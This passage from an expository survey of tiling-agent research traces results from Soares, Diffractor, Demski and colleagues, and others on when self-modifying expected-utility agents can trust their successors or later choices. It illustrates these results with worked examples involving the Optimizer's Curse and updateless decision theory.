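The derivation for shared probabilities already gives one case in which maximizers tile without an artificial function. The group presumably wanted a more general result, perhaps one in which a parent can trust estimates it could not have derived from its own probabilities. That would fit the Vingean principle, but Yudkowsky doesn't explain the choice in the abstract.

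Yudkowsky calls η "extremely artificial." Because it was built to make agents tile, its success would show only that tiling is possible under some condition, and would give no reason to expect a maximizer designed for another purpose to meet that condition. He has no theorem showing that η works as intended, so his "should" expresses only an expectation.

The two findings also leave most of the original question open. The candidate was not sufficient for tiling, but it might still be necessary as one part of a stronger condition. A working η would provide a sufficient condition, but a weaker one might also be enough, so the group still had to look for the exact condition. Yudkowsky left a closely related question open in *Goodhart's Curse*, writing that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which maximizing an estimate of value leads an agent away from the value itself.

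## Later conditions under which expected utility agents keep their own design

To trust a successor, a parent may only need to know that the successor will do no worse than a plan the parent already has. It may not need to show that the successor will make the best choice. Soares (2014) used this lower standard in *Tiling agents in causal graphs* in May 2014, the month of the workshop behind Yudkowsky's report.

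### An agent that only has to beat a fallback

Soares's agent has a utility function, a proof system T and a fallback policy, which it follows when it finds nothing better. One part suggests an action along with a proof in T that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. Another part checks the proof, and the agent takes the action only if the proof is valid. The agent is not a maximizer, because it may miss a better action that it never thought of or could not prove anything about.

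The agent is one node in a causal graph, a network in which each node's state depends on the nodes that feed into it. It builds a successor by taking an action that determines how another node will respond to its inputs. It can approve the successor if it can prove four things in T.

1. The successor either follows its own fallback or acts on a proof, in its own system T′, that an action is at least as good as that fallback.
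2. The successor's fallback is at least as good as the parent's.
3. Whatever T′ proves is true.
4. The parent's action will really install the successor.

The successor then does at least as well as its fallback would after every observation, and therefore also on average. Since its fallback is at least as good as the parent's, the parent can approve the successor without working out what it will do.

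Most of the parent's trust in its successor comes from the third condition. By Löb's theorem, the parent's proof system, T, cannot prove that this condition holds for T itself if T is consistent, so the successor cannot use the same system. Once the condition holds, the Optimizer's Curse cannot arise, because the successor's proofs are about the parent's own conditional expectations and contain no estimation errors.

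Soares also relaxes the fourth condition, since a cosmic ray or another agent could spoil the installation. The parent then values a successfully installed successor at only what its fallback is worth, and averages this with the value of a failed installation. In the earlier example of a risky and a safe act, playing safe is worth 2 and a maximizer is worth 4.2. If playing safe is the fallback for both agents, and 10% of installations fail and yield nothing, the parent values the plan at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. This is less than 2, so the parent cannot use the argument to justify building the successor. The standard protects the parent from bad successors, but here it also rules out a plan that would be worth 0.9 × 4.2 = 3.78 if the successor chose as well as the maximizer.

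### Agents that are uncertain about their own calculations

Standard probability theory assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real agent may not know the result of a long calculation, including the one its successor will use to choose. To handle this kind of uncertainty, Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical inductors in 2016. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. Roughly, if these probabilities were prices in a betting market, no trader with limited computing power could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

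A June 2018 post by Diffractor, listed in LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, describes an agent that chooses between two actions on each turn using a logical inductor's estimates. In the long run, the agent expects no gain from letting another algorithm choose for a fixed number of turns. Abram Demski, the first author of *Understanding Trust*, calls this "a limited tiling result" in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024). The result holds only if the other algorithm ignores both the environment and the inductor's probabilities and is simple enough for the agent to calculate its moves. The agent also gets no feedback on rewrites of its code that it never makes, and small doubts about each step can undermine its trust in itself over a long series of steps.

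In Diffractor's August post, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, each agent chooses both an action and the program that will act next. The argument relies on four assumptions.

1. The agent expects the same utility from "I take an action" as from the action that it will in fact take. This can fail if the agent plays matching pennies against a predictor that always wins. It may value heads and tails at 0.5 each when it imagines them separately, but expect 0 from playing.
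2. The environment is fair, so learning that a maximizer chose some action is not bad news about what the action will achieve.
3. The agent can calculate what a rival program would do next. Diffractor imagines a fair environment that rewards a dance whose steps the agent only half remembers. The agent might hand control to a program that knows the dance, but if it can calculate the program's next move, it can copy the move and stay in control.
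4. The agent trusts its later estimates. Given certain facts, such as which action the later agent picks, its present estimate of an action's utility equals the average it expects its later estimate to have.

The next maximizer could copy any move that another program would make, so it will judge its own choice at least as good. By the fourth assumption, the present agent must agree, so no other program can look strictly better to it than a maximizer. If the agent also breaks ties in favour of maximizers, every later agent will be a maximizer.

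The fourth assumption also rules out the Optimizer's Curse. The successor that estimates a worthless option B at 3 or −3 is right about B on average, but its estimate is 3 whenever it picks B. The assumption requires its estimates to be right on average in those cases. It therefore presupposes that selection does no harm, without giving a reason why an agent should believe this.

Diffractor called the assumption "emphatically false in general" but thought it plausible for facts that the later agent will have settled by the time it chooses. A commenter objected that a logical inductor never becomes certain of a true statement that it cannot prove. Diffractor replied that the argument needs only facts that the agent settles in time, but became less confident in the assumption during the exchange. The proof also needs exact equalities, but a logical inductor only approaches them in the limit.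 The proof fails, too, for an agent that explores by sometimes choosing actions at random, because such an agent does not always maximize expected utility. Without exploration, however, the agent's estimates for actions it never takes may become meaningless.

### Updateless agents

By November 2024, Demski knew of nobody else still working on tiling. Demski had lost interest in the proof-based approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and did not need its suspicious-looking devices. *Understanding Trust* followed in March 2025 and is about agents that use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

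An updateless agent keeps its original probabilities after an observation and chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In counterfactual mugging, it therefore pays the $10 after heads without having committed to do so, which removes one reason for it to modify itself.

Dai described two versions. After an observation o, UDT 1.0 picks the action a that maximizes

E[U | I respond to o with a],

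where E is an average under the original probabilities. UDT 1.1 instead picks a complete policy π, with a response to every possible observation, that maximizes

E[U | my policy is π].

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can differ when several responses have to match. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that chooses between a red and a green button in two rounds, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it puts probability x on pressing green in the other round, green is worth 10x and red is worth 5(1 − x). UDT 1.0 therefore presses red whenever x is below 1/3, and can end up with $5 instead of $10. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, so it presses green both times.

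In their model, a self-modifying action sets the agent's response to some other observation. For each such action, there is another that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits.

The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes only fairness. Any self-modifying policy has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without self-modification. Under fairness the two policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers the self-modifying one. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent chooses all its responses in a single calculation, which leaves it no later decisions to trust, and no realistic agent could plan for every observation in advance.

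UDT 1.0 leaves decisions for later, which can give it a reason to modify itself. In the button game, it would gain by fixing green as its response in the other round. The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming Policy Coordination, which requires that if another policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's responses to be at least as good as its own response. An agent stuck on red in the button game violates this, because pressing green twice is the better policy but red looks better in each round. With fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. But Demski and colleagues object that the agent then trusts itself only through "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

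The third theorem replaces Policy Coordination with assumptions about how the agent understands its own decisions. It also limits each self-modifying action to fixing one other response, which cannot itself be a self-modification. Suppose that after observation o, the agent considers an action that would fix its response to another observation, o′. The proof has five steps.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the self-modification is worth the same as its harmless double would be if the agent were going to make the fixed response to o′ anyway.
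2. Those two responses together are worth no more than the best pair of responses to o and o′.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax ("argmax" means the option with the highest value), the agent loses nothing by leaving its response to o′ open. It expects at least as much from "I will respond with whatever belongs to the best pair" as from the best pair itself.
4. By Action Coordination, the agent is certain that the response to o′ from the best pair is also the one that looks best separately.
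5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is certain that it will choose whichever response looks best separately, since that is the rule of UDT 1.0. The condition about o′ therefore adds nothing, and what remains is the value of the best ordinary action after o.

So the self-modification is worth no more than that ordinary action. This comes closer to explaining self-trust, because the agent knows the rule it will follow without needing to know which actions the rule will produce.

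Demski and colleagues still consider Faith in Joint Argmax too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They also describe the limits on self-modification as severe. In addition, the agent must form expectations about its own expectations, and the framework they cite for doing this consistently is computationally infeasible.

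### Faith in Joint Argmax and the Optimizer's Curse

An agent that expects its later estimates to contain errors may have good reason to commit to a response now. If it thinks its later calculation will be as unreliable as the successor's in the example with the worthless option B, it expects 1 from committing to A and only 0.5 from leaving the choice open. Faith in Joint Argmax excludes both this case and the case of the two oil wells, where always choosing the same well beat maximizing.

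Less damaging forms of the curse can still satisfy the assumption. Suppose that a later calculation has three equally likely results.

| Result of the calculation | Value of A | Value of B | Maximizer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0 | A |
| Second | 0 | 3 | B |
| Third, which overestimates B | 1 | 0 | B |

The maximizer averages 2, while always taking A averages 1.33 and always taking B averages 1, so leaving the choice open is better than committing to either option, as the assumption requires. But an agent that discounted the inflated estimate in the third case would average 2.33. This gain is not a reason for self-modification under the theorem, because the theorem's self-modifying actions can only commit the agent to a particular response. An agent that could rewrite how it forms estimates would have a reason to do so.

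The assumption also concerns only what the agent believes about its later choice. Demski and colleagues note that an agent may satisfy it by overestimating the value of that choice, as the successor with the unreliable estimates of B did. An agent that does not notice the curse in its own estimates may therefore not want to change them.

The assumption thus grants that maximizing at the next stage is good enough, which is the point on which the workshop's candidate condition had failed. Demski and colleagues, Soares, and Diffractor neither mention the Optimizer's Curse nor cite Yudkowsky's 2014 report, and nothing in these works suggests that the report influenced them.

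### Learning to trust later choices

Logical induction is a natural way to model an agent that cannot foresee the results of its own calculations, but it fits badly with updateless decision theory (UDT), because an updateless agent relies on its original probabilities and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to use what it calculates later unless it has a good reason not to.

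Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some demonstration flips. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those flips, the agent should use them to estimate the probability h of heads. It should pay if the expected gain, 100(1 − h), is greater than the expected loss, 10h, which means h is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the flips and pay, because the coin is fair on average. Demski and colleagues have only conjectures about how to get the same behaviour when the agent's uncertainty is about calculations.

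Ed, a mathematics PhD student who also works in quantitative finance, takes a different approach in *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an undated paper that cites a manuscript from September 2025. Ed first allows the Faith in Joint Argmax assumption to fail by up to ε. Then no self-modifying action can look more than ε better than the best ordinary action, because the proof uses the assumption only once and the other steps do not magnify the error. This bound covers only one comparison, so it does not rule out the growing losses that Tětek and colleagues found possible in long chains of imperfect maximizers.

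Ed then considers an agent that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision and learns from the rewards. Under the paper's learning conditions, the average gap between the best available value and the value of the agent's choices tends to zero, as does the average apparent advantage of self-modification. This gives the agent's trust a basis in experience, which the original assumption did not provide.

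An agent's average loss can approach zero even if it never stops making mistakes. If it lost 1 unit in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make 10 mistakes in the first 100 rounds and 100 in the first 10,000, so its average loss per round would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. This matters for self-modification because a single irreversible change could end the learning process.

The first version of Ed's result also assumes that the agent's responses to different observations are statistically independent. Ed offers two ways to drop this assumption. The first is to require that the agent's chosen action be the best one whatever its response to the other observation, although the agent may then miss the best overall policy. The second is for the agent to commit to trying every combination of ordinary responses infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of rounds. This secures the best policy on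 average if the rewards for each combination have a stable mean. Exploration made Diffractor's argument fail, but it does no harm here because the reward lost to it disappears from the average. An agent that decides only once cannot use this second method.

Ed keeps the rule that a self-modification fixes only one response, and the proof uses a single set of estimates to judge both the modified and the unmodified agent. A successor with its own logical inductor would have different estimates, and Ed leaves that case open. Like the earlier works, Ed's paper mentions neither the 2014 report nor the Optimizer's Curse.

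Demski has changed how the model treats self-modification. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), the earlier paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects were known with certainty. A second paper, *Communication & Trust*, gives every action some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. In notes posted as abramdemski (2025), Demski traces the second paper to Scott Garrabrant's idea of letting instances of a UDT agent communicate. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement.

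In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski discusses calibration in preparation for a further theorem. In one sense of the term, a decision problem is calibrated if the agent's probabilities after each observation match the true ones. This would rule out the Optimizer's Curse, because the agent's estimate of an option's value would equal its true expected value given what the agent had observed. Each calibrated problem has an optimal UDT procedure, but the agent needs the right original probabilities to find it, which Demski considers a real drawback of the theory. Demski also accepts that agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances, but would give up calibration only in exchange for more realistic guarantees about learning.

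*Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS, describes a project in which Demski asks when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents AI progress. Because the two can form their estimates differently, neither can assume that the other's estimates equal its own conditional expectations.
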